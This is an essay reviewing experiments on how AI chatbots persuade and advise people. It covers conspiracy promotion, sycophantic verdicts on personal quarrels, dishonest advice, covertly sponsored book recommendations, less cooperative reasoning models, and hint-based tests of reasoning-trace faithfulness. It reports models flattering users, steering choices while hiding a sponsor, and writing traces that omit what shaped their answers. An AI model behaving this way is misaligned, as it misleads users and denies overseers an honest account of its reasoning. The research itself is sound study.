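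Chatbots can also argue people into conspiracy theories. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for it or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed belief substantially, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, so false claims evidently helped it persuade people, unlike the invented facts in Hackenburg's test. This may be because a conspiracy theory is harder to support without false claims than a tax policy is.

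### Why quantity might work

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people's political views by 4.6 points more. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so AI's reputation probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

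The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and AI wrote 294. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to just under 10. Losing two-thirds of its claims therefore cost it less than a third of its influence. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, a rough estimate is

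gain per doubling of claims = 4.2 / log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 2.6 points

On this estimate, going from 2 claims to 4 increases persuasion as much as going from 20 to 40. That fits reasonably well with the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, where one paragraph of reasoning had about as much effect as three. But the limit changed the replies' length, speed and number of claims together, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the impression that long, quick replies make.

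Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that a particular reader cares about, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last explanation is heuristic processing, and some of their evidence favours it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (r = 0.05). But most people can't check a claim about housing policy during a 14-minute chat, even if they think about it carefully.

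According to Petty and Cacioppo, views that rest on cues should fade faster than views that rest on arguments. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the humans did, which counts against the idea that it had just overwhelmed people with text. This evidence is weak, because the later human effect could be anywhere from −1.1 to 1.9 points.

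### Belief about who is speaking

What people believe about the source does affect persuasion in some conversations. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They saw little point in trying to change the AI's mind because they considered its position fixed.

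Yet *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that labels did not change how persuasive over 1,500 Americans found written messages about public policy. The two results are compatible, because readers can't argue with a written message, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If Tomaino's explanation is right, a trace that shows the model considering one view and then dropping it might make users more willing to argue, because the model would look open to persuasion.

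*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning questions to compare a conversation with a bare statement such as "The correct answer is: A". The conversation was much more persuasive, but it added attention and sometimes flattery as well as reasons. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

Their result on feedback is more worrying for personal advice. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time. Someone who takes advice about a quarrel rarely gets such feedback. If a user sends her sister a message the chatbot suggested and the sister stops calling, the user can't tell whether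 a different message would have worked better.

### What a persuader's trace might reveal

It is unclear whether reasoning models persuade better than models that answer immediately. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But models from different companies differ in too many ways for that ranking to isolate the effect of reasoning. A proper comparison would test the same model with reasoning turned on and off.

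Showing people the reasoning trace could make a model less persuasive. A model instructed to change someone's mind might write that the user seems to care about fairness, so it should open with that, and the user would then know it was trying to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy positions, by at least 2 points on each, while a plain label did little. The statistical method pulls the 60 estimates towards their average, so their uniformity is weaker evidence than it seems, but the overall reduction is still informative.

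The similar warning in Costello's conspiracy experiment made no substantial difference, but only 132 people received it, too few to rule out a modest reduction. A summary of the trace would probably protect users less than the raw text, because a summariser could easily leave out a remark about how to handle the reader.

### From political argument to personal advice

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and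 the single open conversation moved them by 21.

The experiment didn't vary reasons separately from the conclusion. It also isn't a clean test of secrecy, because the policy may seldom have come up in eight weeks, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through a political argument. Their conclusion doesn't extend to personal advice, because a user who asks whether to cut off a brother has chosen the topic and wants to read the answer. That exchange is more like the open conversation.

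Advice about a quarrel also differs from political persuasion in a way that probably reduces the force of reasons. Political persuaders supply facts that their listeners lack, such as what a policy costs or what happened when another country tried it. In a quarrel, the user supplies the facts of the case, so the chatbot can add little beyond an implication or a principle. This may be why explanations made the AI's verdicts on headlines more persuasive, while Landes, Francis and Everett detected no benefit from relevant reasons for selling the laptop, since readers of that dilemma already had the facts.

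A chatbot can still add factual claims of its own. It might say that most loans between siblings go unpaid, or that people who apologise quickly repair more friendships. Such claims could persuade the way political statistics do, and a long reasoning trace has room for several. The user is unlikely to check them, but researchers could, even when the verdict has no correct answer.

A political persuader in these experiments also starts with a fixed conclusion, often one the listener rejects. An adviser is supposed to reach a conclusion from what the user says, and the user may have no firm view to defend. That could make people easier to persuade, particularly if they don't suspect a motive. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, warn that people who seek practical and personal advice may be steered towards hidden incentives. But users also influence the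 advice by choosing what to tell the adviser.

An AI adviser can become a persuader during a conversation. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged an AI's analysis, it tended to add arguments and emotional appeals instead of reconsidering. A user who objects that the chatbot has misjudged their brother might get a longer argument for the same judgment. They could send the brother an angry message that evening, even if the effect on their views fades within months, as happened in Hackenburg's follow-up.

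## Experiments with selfish, dishonest and flattering advice

Selfish advice may need less argument than political persuasion, because it pushes people towards something many already want, while political persuaders often push people away from what they already think. Several research teams have tested whether people follow AI advice that favours their own interests, but of these only Landes, Francis and Everett, with their laptop dilemma, also varied the reasons given for the advice. The others measured how readily people follow such advice.

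### Lying for money

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked people to roll a die in private and report the result. They offered 50p per point reported, up to £3 for a six, and paid a random tenth of the participants. Nobody could check an individual report, but the researchers could detect lying across the group because honest reports would average 3.5 and a sixth of them would be sixes.

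The 1,817 participants were in nine groups of about 200. One group got no advice. The others read a short text encouraging honesty or dishonesty, written either by another person or by GPT-J, a 2021 language model that the researchers had trained on the human texts. Four of these groups knew whether a person or GPT-J had written their text, and the other four knew only that both were equally likely. The table shows the results for the groups that didn't know and the group that got no advice.

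| Advice | Average report | Reported sixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from the AI | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.59 | 38.9% |

Knowing that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference, since that group's average report was 4.62. To see how many people lied, assume that everyone who rolled a six reported it. The share of the rest who falsely claimed a six is then

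false sixes = (share of sixes reported − 1/6) / (5/6)

This gives about 5% without advice, 6% after the AI's honest advice and 19% after its dishonest advice. So most people who rolled below a six didn't claim one even when the AI encouraged it, though some will have told a smaller lie, such as reporting a two as a four.

The AI's dishonest advice raised the average report by 0.61, while its honest advice barely changed it. If the groups were equal in size, the two shifts differ by 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.26, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But honest advice had much less room to change reports. Without advice, the average report was only 0.49 above the average expected from honest reporting, whereas it could have risen by 2 points before everyone was claiming a six. The 95% interval for honest advice includes a fall of 0.28, which would have removed more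 than half of the exaggeration. The experiment therefore shows that it is easy to encourage people to lie, but leaves open whether honest advice can reduce lying.

The asymmetry may also be specific to this kind of temptation, since altruistic and selfish advice both shifted decisions in Wolff's everyday dilemmas. People reporting a die roll already know they should report it honestly, so they learn nothing new from advice to do so. Someone unsure whether to lend a friend money might learn something from advice in either direction.

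Leib and colleagues think the advice worked as an excuse for lying. Ratings collected after the task fit this. Among people who knew the source, those who had read dishonest advice rated over-reporting 41 out of 100 for justifiability, compared with 28 for those who had read honest advice. They also thought over-reporting was more common. Adjusting for these and similar ratings reduced the estimated difference between dishonest and honest advice from 0.59 to 0.40, so the ratings could explain about a third of it.

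Causation could also run the other way, because people who had just lied had a reason to call lying justifiable. Leib and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the ratings. They also asked participants to rate responsibility for the report from 0 (entirely the participant) to 100 (entirely the adviser). The average was 28, and people who assigned more responsibility to the adviser did not report higher rolls. If the advice did serve as an excuse, it probably did so more by making the lie seem acceptable than by giving people someone to blame.

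The experiment can't show whether people were influenced by the advice's arguments or just by its permission to lie. The rules required at least 50 words of advice, which left room for a reason or two, and no group read only "report a six". A bare recommendation might have worked just as well. The money also came from the researchers' budget, and someone who would lie to get an extra £1.50 from a university might not do the same to their sister.

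### How other people judge the excuse

People also offer excuses to each other, and advice from an AI seems to serve as an excuse about as well as advice from a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 60 people choose between two ways of dividing points that were worth money. The selfish option gave them 100 points and a climate charity none, while the prosocial option gave them 60 and the charity 40. Some of them first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person. The 60 people were spread over five groups, which is too few to show whether the advice changed anyone's choice. The researchers collected these choices only so that the next stage would have real consequences.

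In that stage, 633 Americans each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them to punish the choosers. Every point spent took 3 from the chooser. On average they spent 5.41 points punishing someone who had chosen selfishly without advice, 4.34 on someone who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 on someone who had ignored prosocial advice. Selfish advice therefore reduced the average penalty for a selfish choice by about a fifth, from about 16 points to 13. The reduction was almost identical whether the advice came from the AI or from a person.

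The judges didn't read the advice. They knew only who had written it and which option it recommended, so they were more lenient towards the chooser simply because someone or something had advised the choice. Reading the reasoning might have made them more lenient if the argument looked good enough to mislead a decent person, or less lenient if it looked weak. The judges were also bystanders. A man whose sibling kept his share of the holiday money after a chatbot called it fair would probably be less forgiving than they were.

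### Flattery after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, provide the main evidence on how flattering advice affects real disputes. They first measured how often 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

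Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be the average of three figures: a gap of 48, apparently in percentage points, on the advice requests, where people affirmed 39% of the time; the models' 51% rate on the Reddit posts; and their 47% rate on the harmful statements. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. The calculation leaves out replies that neither affirmed nor rejected what the user did. On the advice requests, the typical model took a clear side in only about 885 of its 3,027 replies. So the models often took no side, though they usually sided with the user when they did take one.

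Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of an AI siding with the user. In the first two, participants read about one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit and imagined themselves as the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI-written reply that either affirmed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a flattering or critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of flattery compared with criticism, measured on seven-point scales.

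| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
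| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

These differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. The effects on people's view of the conflict were smallest when the conflict was their own, probably because they knew far more about it than the chatbot did. The effect on their willingness to repair it was less than half the size of either effect for imagined conflicts, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to −0.22. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered.

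Calling this the effect of flattery is a little misleading, because the comparison group read criticism. Suppose someone would have rated themselves 4 out of 7 for being in the right. A one-point gap between the groups could mean that flattery raised the rating to 5, that criticism lowered it to 3, or something in between. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply as the comparison, but readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The experiments therefore test fairly well how people respond when a chatbot's verdict is reversed, and they show that people's judgments shift in the same direction. They can't show whether people accept flattery more readily than criticism, so they neither support nor contradict the asymmetry in the die-rolling experiment.

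The experiments also varied how the advice was presented, but did not vary the reasoning. A warm, human tone influenced people's view of the conflict no more than a neutral, machine-like one. People who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it higher than those who believed an AI had, but it changed their view of the conflict by about the same amount. These results weaken the idea that a reasoning trace would increase deference by making the chatbot seem human.

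In the second experiment, flattery had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If displayed reasoning makes a chatbot look more objective, it could make flattery more powerful. This is only a conjecture, because Cheng and colleagues measured how objective the adviser seemed but did not vary it. People may also consider an adviser objective because it has just told them they were right.

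The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The AI's reasoning would have the same fault if it left out the flatmate's side. If the AI considered that side and then dismissed it, the user might feel even more reassured, because the verdict would seem to hold up against an objection.

### A fairer human comparison

*Science*, which published these experiments, later printed a critical letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training models on what users prefer, but saw open questions about the method, including which people a chatbot should be compared with. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, sometimes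 all at once. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They did not settle whether friends and relatives would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do. A close friend might be kinder than a stranger on Reddit, but is also more likely to be affected if the user behaves badly.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that arguing is the norm on Reddit, which would exaggerate the gap. They had people and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advise someone in the same live chat on how much of a possible prize to give to charity. By Cheng's scoring method, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The gap was still large with a matched comparison and a newer model. But affirming someone's plan to give £20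 to a malaria charity may not be a fault, and if it is, it is a milder one than affirming conduct that a whole forum has condemned.

### Convincing advice and unchanged donations

The same experiment is the best evidence that people can admire an AI's advice without acting on it. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of it would go to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third decided alone. The 423 decision-makers knew the money was real.

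People rated the AI as much more rational than the human advisers (5.8 against 4.5 out of 7) and its advice as more convincing (5.0 against 3.5). The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and its odds of giving a reason for its recommendation were about ten times as high. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

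This is weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears. The AI group donated £4.60 less than the group without advice, with a standard error of about £2.90, so the 95% interval runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more. The data can't rule out that talking to the AI reduced donations by a third, but they make it unlikely that the AI made people noticeably more generous.

Given the amounts the AI suggested, an increase in generosity would have been less surprising. It named a figure in 64% of its conversations, averaging £36.70, well above what people in its group went on to give. If the advice did favour generosity, its failure to increase giving fits the die-rolling result, where encouragement to do the right thing also had little effect. But the AI seems to have adjusted its suggestions to the person it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly for a decision,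 it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, whereas in conversation it suggested almost the same amounts as the human advisers did.

Donations changed by about £1 more in conversations where the adviser justified its recommendation, with a standard error of around £2. After the researchers accounted for other features of the conversation, the change was slightly smaller with a justification than without. This comparison doesn't tell us what showing or hiding reasons would do, because advisers may have explained themselves more when someone was hesitating, and the coding counted an adviser who recommended nothing as one who gave no justification. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reasoning reliably means more influence.

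Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that the source of advice affected behaviour in games that set private gain against a shared benefit. An earlier version (2024) reports that people cooperated more and contributed more to a common pool after human advice than after AI advice, and that the effect extended to a game in which one player decides how much to give another. The human advice dealt more with norms, while the AI advice guided readers through the reasoning and concentrated on risk and strategy. More visible reasoning therefore went with more selfish play, but the advice also differed in content. An argument about strategy could make people less cooperative even if they read only its conclusion.

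### Advice that serves a sponsor

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that people mostly fail to notice conflicted advice, even though they have a motive to resist it. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books that came up as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

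| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

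Each participant's accuracy score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of those who used the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias.

Comparing the neutral and promotional chatbots comes closest to isolating the effect of argument. Both put the sponsored books first, but the neutral one only described them, while the promotional one argued for them and raised the share of people choosing them by 34 percentage points. Landes and colleagues could have detected a far smaller effect when they added reasons to advice on selling a laptop. But the promotional chatbot did more than add reasons to a fixed recommendation. It also raised doubts about the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than anything the chatbot said in favour of the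 sponsored books, although it praised those books so consistently that the analysis could hardly have detected an effect of praise.

This matters for displayed reasoning because a trace that weighs several options looks careful. If it lists problems with every option except one, a reader could mistake the bias for diligence. This could also happen without a sponsor. If a user would rather not visit their mother, a flattering chatbot could list the drawbacks of going on Saturday, going on Sunday and phoning instead, but not the drawbacks of staying at home.

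The labels and warning reduced the sponsored share by 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −12.5 to +1, so a modest benefit is possible. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that the chatbot aimed to persuade them reduced its influence on their political views. People also lost very little by being steered in the book experiment. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the chosen book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 points in the three groups with a promotional chatbot. People would presumably examine a recommendation more carefully when more is at stake, such as when choosing an expensive lawyer.

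In the donation experiment, people considered advisers less manipulative the more the advisers agreed with them (a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers). Users might therefore find it especially hard to notice when a chatbot that flatters them is steering them towards a sponsor.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments tests both selfish and prosocial advice, each with and without the reasoning shown. Landes and colleagues come closest, comparing selfish advice with and without relevant reasons, but they did not do the same for altruistic advice, and the laptop sale was hypothetical. Krügel and colleagues varied the argument for both answers to the footbridge dilemma, but neither answer benefits the person giving it.

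Park and colleagues already have suitable dilemmas for the full comparison. Four of their eight set personal achievement against concern for others, for example in deciding whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. But every reply included reasons, and participants chose an adviser rather than a course of action.

The missing experiment needs four groups of people who face the same choice, with real money at stake for someone else. Two groups get selfish advice and two get prosocial advice, and within each pair only one group sees the reasoning. If each term below is a group's average movement towards the advice it received, then

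excuse effect = (selfish, shown − selfish, hidden) − (prosocial, shown − prosocial, hidden)

A positive result would mean that reasoning makes selfish advice more persuasive by a larger amount than it does prosocial advice, as the excuse account predicts. If reasoning makes both kinds of advice more persuasive by a similar amount, both brackets would be positive and the result would be close to zero. A fifth group that receives no advice would provide the baseline for measuring how far advice moves people.

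Such an experiment would have to be large. Reports in the die-rolling task had a standard deviation of about 1.5. If showing the reasoning increased the effect of dishonest advice by half, adding 0.3 to the average report, and did not change the effect of honest advice, the excuse effect would be 0.3. With n people in each group, its standard error would be 3/√n, so an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 780 people per group, or more than 3,100 in the four groups. Leib and colleagues had about 200 per group. The die-rolling task would also be a poor choice because honest advice had so little room to lower the reports. Dividing money with another participant would leave more room for advice to shift choices in either direction.

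A harder problem is whether to ask people, before showing them the advice, what they want to do. Without that answer, researchers can't identify the people who were looking for an excuse, but asking could commit people to their first choice. In the donation experiment, the amount people first named accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Researchers could ask only half of each group, which would also show how much the question changes the result, but this would require even more participants.

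## What models write when they reason about moral and social choices

The harm from deferring to models depends partly on what advice they give when nobody scripts it and whether the reasoning they display reflects what led to that advice. Researchers can test both without human readers by giving models a choice and studying what they choose and write.

### Reasoning and cooperation

In the public goods game that Li and Shirado used, a player who puts 100 points into the common pool loses 50 points overall, and the other three players gain 150 in total.

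In Li and Shirado's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed points in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When they told it to write out five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation fell by roughly 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. In one five-step answer, GPT-4o went through the results of contributing the points and of keeping them, and ended by maximising its own interest.

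They then took five models that answer directly and compared them with reasoning counterparts, such as OpenAI's o1. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players could give 100 points to the other, who would receive 200. In the dictator game, the model decided how much of its 100 points to give away.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Contributed to the pool (of 100) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Share given away as dictator |
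|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 64 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 50% → 10% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same model with and without thinking. Thinking made both Claude and Qwen less generous, but the size of the effect differed greatly. Claude still contributed nearly every time, while Qwen stopped contributing altogether. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, though it gave away half its points in the dictator game.

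The cooperative choice was always Option A, so some of the drop could come from reasoning models being less inclined to pick the first option. That can't explain the drop in the dictator game, which had no options to pick from. Reasoning had less consistent effects on punishment. For instance, o1 gave up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player in 59 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 did so slightly more often than V3.

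Li and Shirado also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds together. A group that cooperated fully would have gained 4,000 points. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 on average, and groups of only o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 at first did better than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, until GPT-4o began to contribute less too. Early reasoning models also tended to free-ride in similar simulations where players could pay to punish or reward each other.

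### Newer models

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the pattern has not held up well in their successors. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. Claude 3.5, which answers directly, cooperated in 56.8% of rounds, and Claude 4.6, which can reason first, in 56.7%. GPT-4o cooperated in 42.9% and GPT-5.2 in 54.4%. The newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time with a generous opponent and 17.7% with an exploitative one.

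The newer models also understood the game better. De Melo and colleagues added a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. The older models cooperated in only about 60% of rounds. When they defected, it was often to match an opponent they expected to defect. The newer models always cooperated. This suggests that some of the older models' choices, generous or not, came from misunderstanding the payoffs.

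The newer models' choices diverged in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Against a generous opponent, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation, and otherwise took the opponent's facial expressions into account. Many personal dilemmas, such as whether a tenant who is moving abroad should tell the landlord about a cracked sink, resemble a last round. How often a model cooperates on average would be a poor guide to its advice in these situations.

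De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations differ in training and size as well as reasoning. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones did not in the main runs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) allows a closer comparison, because two of the 25 models came in versions with and without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, and the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 39.3% and 39.8%. Differences between developers were far larger. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, but that gap is hard to interpret because the largest models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other.

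Thinking may have had a small effect because it added deliberation to answers that already contained some, since Affonso also collected visible reasoning from the models without a thinking mode. Li and Shirado's direct answers, by contrast, left little room for deliberation.

How often Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated depended heavily on the game's set-up. It contributed in all 100 of Li and Shirado's public goods trials, but Affonso recorded 8.3% cooperation from it across ten games. Affonso's games mostly ran for a stated ten rounds, with randomly ordered options and opponents who often defected, while Li and Shirado's model made one choice without knowing whether the game would continue. Because a cooperation rate describes a model in a particular game, it is risky to infer from it how the same model advises someone about a shared kitchen.

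### Playing and advising

A more basic problem with using these games to predict advice is that a model that gives away its points loses nothing it could have spent. When it advises a person, the money belongs to someone who asked for help, and the model's training to be helpful may lead it to side with that person. A model could therefore be generous in games and still advise users to be selfish.

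Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Some prompts told the model that it had the money, and in others a user who had the money asked what to offer. The stakes ranged from $10 to $10,000. The table gives approximate offers to a human recipient, derived from their regression estimates and averaged over the stakes.

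| Model | Offer on its own behalf | Offer it advised the user to make |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 62% |

All six models advised the user to offer less than the model offered when deciding for itself. For Llama 3.3 the difference was 55 points. Similarly, in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave away the whole prize when deciding for itself but advised people to donate much less. When the recipient was another AI, however, three of the six models advised the user to offer more than the model itself offered.

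The wording of the prompts may partly explain why the model was less generous when advising. The user's request began "I need your help with an economic problem", which invites the textbook answer of offering almost nothing, because a rational recipient accepts any gain. The prompt in which the model played for itself had no such opening. Each situation also had only one wording, so the 50 repetitions show that the model answers that prompt consistently, but not that advising in general makes it less generous.

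The lowest offers would probably also be bad for the user. People in experiments typically offer 40% to 50%, and recipients often reject offers they consider greedy, so someone who followed GPT-5 mini's advice to offer about 4% could easily end up with nothing. A persuasive trace would make that worse, because the argument that any gain beats none is logical but doesn't match how people behave.

Araujo and Uhlig did not switch reasoning on and off, so their results don't show whether reasoning widens the gap between playing and advising. Testing that would mean giving the same model a fixed set of user requests with reasoning on and off, and counting how often it recommends the option that leaves someone else worse off. A good set would include requests about money as well as other matters, such as lifts to the airport and who hosts Christmas.

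### Whether traces report what shaped the answer

A trace can be unselfish and well argued and still misreport what produced the advice. The usual test of faithfulness involves planting a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in chemistry believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the trace acknowledges it:

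faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer that the trace attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Anthropic researchers got the best-known results when they ran the test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader who took length as a sign of openness would have been wrong about these two models.

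Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and neither model size nor trace length predicted them well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement, so the increase isn't good evidence of progress.

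How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but the professor's opinion only 53.9% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for the hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Those last two hints are the closest to what happens in personal advice, where a user might write that their therapist agrees with them, or that the chatbot said yesterday that their sister was out of line. If the exam results carry over, a trace is more likely to leave out these influences than an obvious breach of the rules.

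These figures depend a lot on what counts as acknowledgement. The 53.9% for the professor's opinion came from an AI judge that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method, which accepted any trace containing certain phrases about the professor, gave 97.3%. A trace that discloses a hint may still misrepresent its effect. For example, a model might write that a professor favours C, say it will solve the problem independently, and then answer C. Similarly, when a user describes a quarrel, a trace might note how upset the user is, promise to be fair to both sides, and then side with the user.

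What users see also depends on whether they read the trace or only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and answers for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by the hint.

| Where the hint's words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
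| Neither | 11.8% |

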